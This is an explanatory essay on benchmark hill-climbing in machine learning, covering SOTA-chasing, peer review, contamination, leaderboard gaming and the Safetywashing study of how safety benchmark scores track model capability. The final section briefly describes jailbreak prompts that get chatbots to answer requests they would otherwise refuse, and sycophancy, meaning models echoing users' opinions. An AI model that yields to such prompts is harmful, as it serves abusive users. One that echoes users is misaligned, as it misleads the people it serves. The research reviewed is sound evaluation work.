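# Hill-climbing on benchmarks in machine learning research, its critics, and its effect on AI safety research

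## How competing for the top score became the norm in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn to make predictions from examples. Its researchers compare their work on benchmarks, which are shared datasets or sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The best score reported so far on a benchmark is called the state of the art, or SOTA. Much research in the field consists of hill-climbing, which means changing a model or method step by step and keeping whatever raises the score. Supporters credit hill-climbing with much of the field's progress since the 1980s. Critics object that it fills the literature with papers that report small numerical gains and add little understanding. The argument now extends to AI safety research, where people disagree about whether a higher score on a safety test indicates a safer model or only a more capable one.

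### A simple case of hill-climbing

To build a program that sorts photographs into categories such as "cat", "bus" and "teapot", researchers might start with 60,000 correctly labelled photographs. The program learns from 50,000 of them, the training set, and the researchers test it on the other 10,000, the test set. They keep the two sets separate because a program can memorise the photographs it learns from, so its score on those is little evidence of how well it will sort new ones.

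Suppose the first version labels 7,600 of the test photographs correctly, a score of 76%. The builders add layers to the network, the score rises to 76.8%, and they keep the layers. They crop the photographs differently, the score falls to 76.5%, and they undo the change. After forty more trials, the program scores 79.1%. If the best published result was 78.9%, they have a new state of the art and quite possibly a paper, though they may have no idea why the extra layers helped. With each trial, their choices have also picked up a little information about the test photographs, and a separate literature studies how much that distorts the score.

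*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a method is state of the art only with respect to a particular dataset, split, metric, resource budget and date. A leaderboard, the public table that ranks models by score, can normally show that a method achieved a certain score and beat certain rivals under matched conditions. Researchers need further evidence to show that the new idea caused the gain, that the gain holds on other data, or that the method helps solve a real problem.

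### From toy problems to the common task framework

Early AI had no shared measure of progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs the history from 45 interviews, archives and some 90,000 papers. The researchers who gathered at Dartmouth College in 1956 could not agree on what intelligence was, so they could not agree on what counted as progress towards it. They demonstrated programs on toy problems, such as moving virtual blocks around, but the programs rarely worked on anything harder. Their main American patron, the defence research agency now called DARPA, gave a few universities large grants with few conditions. Many of its programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, they relied partly on how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grantees' faces looked. In the 1980s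 companies oversold expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules, and when these disappointed, the funding dried up.

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, likened the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and funders mostly avoided the field afterwards. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed funding it again through a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the team with the most correct words would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. DARPA called this the common task framework. Koch and Peterson argue that it appealed to the agency because it let officials quantify the return on their funding immediately. Officials could also understand the results without taking a side in disputes about language or the mind. Researchers lost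 autonomy, however, because DARPA now chose the problems and decided what counted as solving them.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first competition in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical one from the company BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed the statistical method as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. The next year five more teams entered and it won easily. The scoring rule was crude, since it ignored meaning and counted every word equally, but the results settled a long-running argument. Researchers in other areas adopted the format, and Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the major conferences.

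The 2012 ImageNet contest cemented the norm. ImageNet was a benchmark of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and a neural network named AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design closely followed a network from 1989, but it was much larger. Its makers trained it on graphics chips, which let them use 60 million adjustable parameters where the older network had 10,000. From 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while work on other methods did not grow. Koch and Peterson hold benchmarking partly responsible for this narrowing. When researchers are judged by how much they improve the record, their safest career move is to make a small change to the current record-holder. Koch and Peterson give equal weight to cheap computing, large datasets and technology companies' money, so their history does not show that scoring alone produced the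 "monoculture" of their title.

Tests became broader with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. MMLU, a widely used test, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. Companies now choose which benchmarks to highlight when they release a model, and *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) presents evidence that many of these serve market positioning more than measurement. The makers of these benchmarks claim to test knowledge or reasoning in general, but most of the questions come from science and mathematics.

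### The case for a common score

The best defence of the norm comes from people who can also see its absurd side. In *Benchmarking Culture*, a talk published in March, Recht (2026) starts from the observation that machine learning is only prediction from examples. No proof can guarantee that a rule which worked on past examples will work on the next ones, so researchers have to test the rule in a way that convinces other people. They do this by sharing data and code, an arrangement the statistician David Donoho calls "frictionless reproducibility". When the data, the code and the scoring rule are all public, a stranger can rerun an experiment, check the claimed number and start improving on it the same week, without trusting the person who made the claim.

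Recht credits the culture of competing for top scores with achievements including the field's turn to neural networks after ImageNet and the success of AlphaFold, a program for predicting protein structures that proved itself in a contest and led to a Nobel Prize. Moritz Hardt has found that model rankings tend to replicate on new data, which bears on how much the results can be trusted. Recht also admires the field's candour about how far "ruthless competition" drives it.

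In the same talk, Recht argues that once people insist on an evaluation that is numerical and fair to everyone, they end up averaging over many cases, and everything then turns into optimising the average. This suits tasks with agreed right answers much better than it suits chatbots or coding assistants, which users judge by experience. Recht expects buyers to decide which of these products are better, and says "no leaderboard will help us do that."

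### How peer review enforces the norm

Researchers chase record scores because those scores get papers accepted. Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences. In *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, Rogers and Augenstein (2020) write that conference reviewers must rank very different kinds of papers to find the best quarter, although papers near the cut-off hardly differ in merit. (NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language.) In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate sets of reviewers. The two sets disagreed on 57% of the accepted papers, so a rerun would have rejected over half of them, as Rogers and Augenstein point out in The Gradient's *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*.

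Unpaid reviewers faced with a question they can't answer tend to answer an easier one. Judging whether an idea is sound may take a day, while checking whether its score is the highest in the table takes a minute, so "does not beat SOTA" becomes a reason to reject. Rogers argued against this habit in an April 2020 blog post, "Reject-if-not-SOTA", and again in the later paper, saying that a method can be worth publishing because it needs less data or computing, or because people can understand how it works, even if its predictions are no better. The habit also pushes researchers into an arms race for data and hardware. Because records fall so quickly, requiring comparison with the latest model can make an experiment out of date before researchers submit it.

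Critics call the result SOTA-chasing: research that aims at a new best score and adds little understanding. The way conferences assign papers to reviewers is partly to blame. Authors who cannot count on a reviewer from their own subfield need an argument that will work on any reviewer, and a record score is one. If this is the cause, scolding reviewers will do little good. It would help more to have specialists assign papers, to recruit reviewers from the researchers a submission cites, and to give conferences leaders who stay long enough to plan past the next deadline. Rogers and Augenstein propose better matching too, along with separate review forms for different types of paper, editorial priorities announced in advance, and an end to the single overall score. None of this is new, as they concede, but no one has had the time and standing to carry it out.

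Without benchmark scores, however, reviewers would still have too many papers and too little time, and they would fall back on the other shortcuts that Rogers and Augenstein list, such as fluent English, a fashionable topic and a well-known laboratory. Rogers and Augenstein cite a study in which psychologists resubmitted 12 published articles, under the names of unknown authors, to the journals that had already printed them. Many were rejected for faulty methods. A record score on a public test set gives an unknown student at least one piece of evidence that does not depend on taste or reputation. This seems to me the hardest point for the critics to answer, although records increasingly go to the laboratories with the most computing power, which partly weakens it.

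The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences, has tried to stop reviewers from rejecting papers just because their results are not state of the art (SOTA). In *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*, Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues (2023) put "reject if not SOTA" on a list of 14 discouraged shortcuts, up from eight in 2020. Their figures also show the obstacles to changing how reviewers work. The conference received 4,864 submissions, the default load was six papers per reviewer, and at least 26% of reviewers were students. Of the reviewers who answered a survey, 13.4% said they would probably never find time for training in any format. ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, now tells reviewers that SOTA results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and authors can report reviews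 that break its guidelines.

The strain has grown since. In *What is the purpose of ACL conferences* (2026), Reiter expects the conference system to collapse under the number of submissions unless it changes. In *I am worried by NLP research culture* (2026), Reiter attributes the trouble to career pressure, because many people now need a certain number of conference papers to start or finish a doctorate or get promoted, and care less about what they find out.

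### How much evidence stands behind a record

Reviewers who rely on the top score assume that it reflects a better method. In *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, Beckham (2022) complained that many published comparisons are not statistically significant. In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) quantified the problem, starting by counting how many accepted papers use the phrase "state of the art" or a variant in their abstracts.

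| Conference | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR (computer vision) | 53% | 41% |
| AAAI (AI in general) | 37% | 36% |
| ACL (language) | 33% | 20% |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 29% | 24% |
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 25% | 28% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 22% | 23% |

A keyword count includes papers that merely mention the state of the art and misses those that claim the top result in other words, such as "the best performance". The drop at ACL could reflect the association's campaign, but there was a drop of about the same size at CVPR, which is outside the ACL system.

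Oh then took ten public leaderboards, covering language, speech, images, video, tables and time series, and compared the top models on each in pairs, usually 20 models and 190 pairs. The usual rule declares model A better than model B if A has the better average over all the tasks. Oh asked three further things of each winner:

- **Effect size.** Divide the average gap between the two models by the standard deviation of that gap across tasks. The result should exceed 0.2, the conventional mark of a small effect.
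- **Win rate.** The winner should do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Breakdown point.** It should take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to overturn the ranking.

A hypothetical example shows how an average can mislead. Model A beats model B by 12 points on one of ten tasks and loses by 1 point on each of the other nine. A's average is 0.3 points higher, so it gets the top score. Yet the effect size is below 0.1, and B would rank first if the one task A won were removed.

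Oh called a comparison fragile if the winner failed any of three tests. The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series benchmark, and was below half on four of the ten leaderboards. Across all 1,702 pairs, it was about 52%. Counting a failure on any of the three tests raises these figures; on MMLU, the failure rate for each test alone was at most 35%. But the thresholds are lenient, and fragility on MMLU was worst among the top ten models, where researchers compete for records. Increasing the number of MMLU subjects from 7 to all 57 did not reduce fragility. The gap between first and second place on MMLU was 0.0007.

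Oh would keep leaderboards and grants that an average is a reasonable way to pick a model quickly, but proposes that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and also report win rates. Individual authors who do this lose out to rivals who make bolder claims, so Oh wants conferences to require it of everyone, much as medical journals came to require standard reporting of clinical trials.

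### Distrust, and an alternative

For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. Seven knew that companies can tune models to a fixed benchmark. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art, and one called it "a tradition". The researchers in human–computer interaction, systems and privacy reported no such pressure, which suggests that the norm comes from particular fields rather than from working with language models.

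Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding, that all eight participants distrust leaderboards but use them anyway, looks weaker in light of their own counts. They coded this attitude in six people, five had barely heard of leaderboards before, and only three used them to narrow down a choice of model. There is firmer evidence that people relied on advice instead, since seven of the eight chose models mainly on the recommendations of colleagues and other people they trusted. The sample is small and was recruited partly through personal contacts, so this result is only suggestive, but it is what defenders of a common score would predict.

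Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that a different kind of evidence should count. In this scheme, an idea is a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does. It should predict a "signature", a pattern that anyone can look for in a real model, and the researcher then designs an experiment to detect that pattern. One example is mixup, which trains a model on blends of two images and of their labels. The idea is that this makes the model behave smoothly between examples, and the signature is that its output should change roughly in a straight line as one image fades into the other. A researcher can measure that directly on modest hardware, whether or not the model breaks any record. Diaz-Rodriguez wants reviewers to judge whether the claim is clear and open to refutation, and not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks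 a new best score. Some safety researchers similarly complain that benchmarks crowd out ideas no one can yet score.

Diaz-Rodriguez considers the objection that researchers who design their own tests can tune them, even unconsciously, to confirm a favourite idea, whereas a public benchmark is harder to manipulate. Diaz-Rodriguez responds that researchers should state precisely what pattern their idea predicts and add negative controls, cases in which the pattern should not appear. This would catch some self-deception, but reviewers would still have to judge whether the prediction really follows from the idea and whether the controls are the right ones. Reviewers with six papers each lack the expertise and time to do that.

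## What competition does to the scores

Reviewers reward higher scores, so researchers look for ways to raise them, including some that don't improve the model. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone tries to use it to control events. Researchers usually quote a simpler version, known as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less accurate once people make it a target.

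Critics of benchmarks cite the law when discussing at least four different problems. Adaptive overfitting happens when researchers choose among many versions of a model by their scores on one test set, and so fit the quirks of that set. Contamination means that the model's training data included test questions or close copies of them. Selective reporting means publishing the good results and leaving out the rest. A test can also lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its makers say it measures. These problems need different remedies. New questions of the same kind will expose a model that has memorised the old ones, but they won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

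### How far luck can raise a score

Suppose a program sorts photographs correctly 90% of the time, and a team tests it on 10,000 of them. A different 10,000 would give a slightly different score. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The team then builds 100 versions, all exactly as good as the original, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will on average score about 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. It will appear to be about 90.75% accurate, but on new photographs it will score about 90%.

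Real versions gain less, because they make mostly the same mistakes. An unusually easy set of photographs raises all their scores together, so no version gains an advantage. Luck can separate two versions only on the photographs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Two unrelated programs with 90% accuracy would differ on 18% of the photographs. If any two of the 100 versions differ on only 5%, the winner's expected bonus shrinks from 0.75 points to about 0.4. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often 66 models built for ImageNet agree. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent.

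A team can bias its score more than this if it uses earlier scores to build the next version. It could make 100 programs that guess at random, keep those that happen to beat chance on the test set, and combine them by majority vote. The combined program would score well on that test set but do no better than chance on new data. Mania and colleagues explain that this strategy can bias a score by as much as √(k/n) for k models and n test items, which comes to 10 points in the example above. If researchers came near this limit, public test sets would soon be useless.

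Today's tests often have far fewer than 10,000 items, so even ordinary luck can affect the scores. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, has 500 tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew random samples of these tasks and re-ranked the 173 entries each time, to see how much the top score depended on the particular tasks in the test. They estimated that the top score of 79.2%, shared by two entries, was overstated by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025 were smaller than this, although the estimate is for the February 2026 leaderboard and may not apply to every earlier month. Their method could not clearly separate the top 13 entries. Halving the overstatement would take about four times as many tasks.

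### New test sets for old models

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade, and they generally expected that much of the reported progress came from overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images in ten classes. They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and ran the old models on the new images.

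| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet | best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Every model did worse on the new tests. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss amounted to about five years of progress. But the order of the models barely changed, and the better models lost less. Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Overfitting should have shrunk the later models' advantage on new images, because those models had benefited from more rounds of tuning on the old ones.

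Recht and colleagues favour the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers whether each candidate image showed the given class, and they built three ImageNet test sets that differed in how often the workers said yes. All the images were correctly labelled. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one set, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the set with the highest agreement. A small choice in how to pick the images therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points. The experiment does not rule out one form of overfitting, in which tuning inflates every model's score by about the same amount and leaves the ranking intact.

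The new tests still resembled the old ones, so in *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as unlike ImageNet as they could. It is the same size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but has none of the same classes. A program picked the images from a crawl of the web by matching captions to class names, and no person checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to models of the early 2020s, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. The designs ranked in the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion.

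This is strong evidence that the large gains on ImageNet were real, but weaker evidence about small ones, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose landmark designs, which tend to be far apart in accuracy. Among models with similar accuracy in the 2019 experiment, the one ranked fourth on the original ImageNet test rose to first on the new test, and the former leader fell to third. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored models against corrected labels and found that, among the stronger models, gains on the original labels tracked gains on the corrected ones less closely. Several models already agreed with the corrected labels better than ImageNet's own labels did, so a model could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

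### Why language models are a harder case

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". A score of 83% is a poor predictor of accuracy on other photographs, but a model that outscores another on one dataset will probably do so on the next. Hardt doubts that rankings are as reliable for language models.

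Nobody outside the companies that build language models knows what those models trained on. In the ImageNet era, everyone used the same training set, so a better score indicated a better method. A language model learns from a large part of the internet, and a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. Hardt compares it to a worse student who prepared better for the exam. The remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before the test. Researchers can do this with models they are able to train, but not when a company offers only paid access.

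Hardt's other reason is that benchmarks for language models combine many tasks into one ranking, and every way of combining them has faults. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by how many head-to-head comparisons they win across five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads by 3 wins to 2. Then a weak model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins, but finishes between B and A on the other two. B gains five wins over C and A gains only three, so B now leads by 7 to 6, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular benchmarks in this way.

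Averaging the scores avoids this fault but makes the ranking easier to manipulate. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model on top. On a suite of 24 tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks if the leaderboard averages scores and 22 if it counts wins. A large gain on a few tasks can raise an average a lot, whereas a win counts the same whatever the margin.

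### Contamination and training for the test

SWE-bench Verified is an example of contamination. Its tasks come from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after experienced programmers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

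OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, over as many as 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions. Gemini reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix when given little more than a task's ID. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but it did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

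Faulty tests made the contamination worse. Programmers audited 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had often failed, and judged 59.4% of them to be materially flawed. Some tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. In one case the hidden tests called a new function by name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. A model that has memorised the published fix would pass such a test, but a competent programmer who hasn't seen it probably wouldn't. The 59.4% applies only to problems selected for being difficult for a model, but the audit still found about 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500, or one in six. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

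A developer can also train for a test without seeing its questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test made to resemble the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. Since Arena questions come from real users, some of the gain may be useful to people who ask similar things, but it is a poor sign of general ability. Access to the data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly downloadable weights had together received about 30%.

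### Choosing which results to show

Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. To measure how much this practice can raise a score, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies was well within the margin of error, so a company that submits many versions and publishes only the best can raise its score through luck. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They asked the Arena's organisers to publish the score of every submitted version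 and limit the number of private versions.

Companies have more freedom to choose benchmarks in their own announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. A buyer comparing two companies' models will therefore often find no shared test in their announcements. These figures do not prove that companies hid bad results, because some of the models do different jobs and the study left out the longer technical documents in which developers report more. But most people read the announcements instead, and companies do not have to include tests on which their models did badly.

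### Tests of the wrong thing

A benchmark can mislead even without leaks. The ImageNet contest let a program make five guesses for each photograph and counted the answer as correct if any guess matched the official label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a picture of a dog sitting in a street, for which a program guesses two breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five guesses are plausible, but the answer counts as an error if the official label is something else. By one estimate, about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one reasonable label.

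People can look at a photograph and agree that the rule was too strict, but it is much harder to say what would count as a correct measure of "reasoning". *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half tested abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness without a clear and agreed definition, and only half gave reasons to think they measured what they were supposed to. About 38% reused earlier benchmarks or exams, which increases the risk of contamination. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A test without a clear definition may still be good, but readers have no way to find out. This is a particular problem for safety, where people often disagree about the quality being measured.

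### When a test wears out

Even a sound benchmark eventually stops separating the best models, which is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by dividing the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The smaller the result, the more saturated the benchmark. The paper rated 29 of the 60 as highly or very highly saturated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the difference was not statistically significant, and benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

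The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated uncertainty. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replaced the number of test items with its square root, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. Under this rule, a lead of 90% over 88% on such a test could be due to chance. Under the ordinary formula, the same lead is more than four standard errors, far too large to be chance. When they switched to the ordinary formula, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category of saturation, although their order changed little. The study is therefore a better guide to which benchmarks are most saturated than to how many are. Saturation is also not always a failure, since models may bunch together at the top because they have mastered the task.

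### Private tests and their limits

The most common defence is to keep the questions or answers secret. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adopted it on a large scale in October 2026 with version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The index combines nine evaluations, and the private ones carry 60% of the weight, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had just entered the previous version in fourth place, and the change dropped it to ninth, as Pearl (2026) reported in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*.

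Kimi may have dropped on the new index because Moonshot had trained it for the old tests, a practice now nicknamed "benchmaxxing", or because it is weaker at the different tasks in the new index. Pearl quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks that American models are ahead in mathematics and science because Chinese laboratories have not made these subjects a priority. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give Kimi public and private questions of the same type and difficulty. A much higher score on the public questions would point to contamination or training for the test.

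Keeping a test secret makes its answers harder to memorise but doesn't solve the other problems. Xu and colleagues point out that luck raises the top score on a small private test just as it does on a public one. Although the Arena constantly received new questions, companies could still submit many versions of a model and pick the best. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private tests stay useful for longer, though they examined only four. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from rerunning the experiment or checking the questions for mistakes. It took that kind of inspection to expose the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

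Another defence is to keep adding questions that current models get wrong. But Hardt's group has proved that progress can stall after a few rounds of this, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Someone also still has to decide what the questions should be about. "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," wrote the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*. Lambert grants that raising a score is expensive, but thinks researchers know far better how to do that than how to create a meaningful test for the most capable models.

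## The 2024 Safetywashing study of safety benchmarks

A score on a safety benchmark can rise without anyone working on safety. Suppose a company trains a larger model on more text and changes nothing else. If the old model answered 50% of the questions on a truthfulness test correctly and the new one answers 60%, the company can accurately announce a ten-point gain on a safety benchmark. A safety researcher who spent the same year raising that score with a cleverer method may have achieved only what the larger model would have achieved anyway.

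In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with the same models' general ability, and found that scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed ability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, came up with the idea for the study.

### What would count as progress in safety

Adam Scholl had proposed the word "safetywashing" in a 2022 blog post, also titled *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing. His example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve on which the oil company Chevron reportedly spent little, while spending many millions to advertise it. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using "safetywashing" in 2018.

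Scholl was writing about people who misleadingly portray their projects as good for safety. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for any case in which someone presents a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, on purpose or not. Companies do it for public relations, and researchers do it to win grants. It also happens when readers assume that a paper is about safety because a safety team wrote it. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should instead aim for differential safety progress, meaning improvement in a safety property beyond what comes from greater capability alone.

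The study covers only benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an online post about the paper, calls these "hill-climbing" benchmarks. (The screen name adamk belongs to Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper.) The study leaves aside "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some level of ability. The same questions can serve both purposes. A government might use a quiz on dangerous biology to find out how much a model knows, while a researcher might use it as a target for methods that remove the knowledge.

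### How the study measured capability

Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models from eight developers, all with publicly downloadable weights. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. The analysis had four steps.

1. **Put the scores on one scale.** The researchers ran the models on 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common sense. For each benchmark they subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, so that +1 always means one standard deviation better than the average model.
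2. **Reduce 12 numbers to one.** A plain average would give every benchmark the same weight. The researchers instead used principal component analysis, which picks the weights that spread the models' totals as far apart as possible. Benchmarks on which the same models tend to do well get more weight. The resulting total, the first principal component, is the model's capabilities score.
3. **Compare rankings.** They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, always arranged so that a higher score means safer. They then calculated how well the two rankings agree. This is the capabilities correlation.
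4. **Repeat with computing power.** They estimated how much computation went into training 21 of the models, and correlated that with the safety scores too.

The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models on the 12 benchmarks. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the best single score would account for only about a fifth of the variation in a sample of this size. These models therefore differ mostly in one broad ability. In the comments on the post, adamk guessed that a plain average would have led to much the same results.

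The study measures agreement between rankings with a Spearman correlation, which runs from 100% for identical order to −100% for reversed order. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4. The correlation is then 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80%.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks they used correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they call any correlation below 40% low.

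### What the correlations showed

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | answering questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | judging everyday moral situations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
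| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Calibration error | stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% | not given |
| Human-written jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests despite trick prompts | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding unethical choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% |

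The figure for calibration error is a correlation with accuracy on MMLU, the 57-subject test, and not with the capabilities score.

On the first five benchmarks, a developer could expect a better score just from training a bigger model. On the last three, the more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues describe MACHIAVELLI's correlation as low, but −49.9% is a moderately strong negative correlation.

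The results for ethics suggest a difference between what a model knows and what it tends to do, or its propensity. Capable models did well on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, but they were also more inclined to agree with whatever the user believed. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction only tentatively, and insist that researchers measure each new benchmark's correlation with general ability instead of assuming that it is low for tests of propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025), a later test of harmful tendencies, found almost no relationship between safety and general ability, with a correlation of about 0.10.

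BBQ tests for social bias with short stories about people from different groups, and its two halves had very different correlations. In the ambiguous half, the story doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names a culprit anyway may be relying on a stereotype. This half had a correlation of −37.3%. In the other half, the story gives the answer, so it is mostly a reading test, and BBQ includes it as a comparison for the first. Its correlation was 76.8%. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported this second half as a safety result for its Gemma models, which is the study's clearest example of safetywashing by a developer.

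Results for tests of resistance to attack were similarly divided. Two older benchmarks, which contain sentences chosen or altered to make the language models of the time give wrong answers, had correlations with ability of 65.5% and 81.5%. Three sets of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, had correlations between −28% and −43%. People justify both kinds of test with much the same argument, that a safe system must withstand an adversary, but no one could have predicted from that argument alone that ability would help with one kind and not the other.

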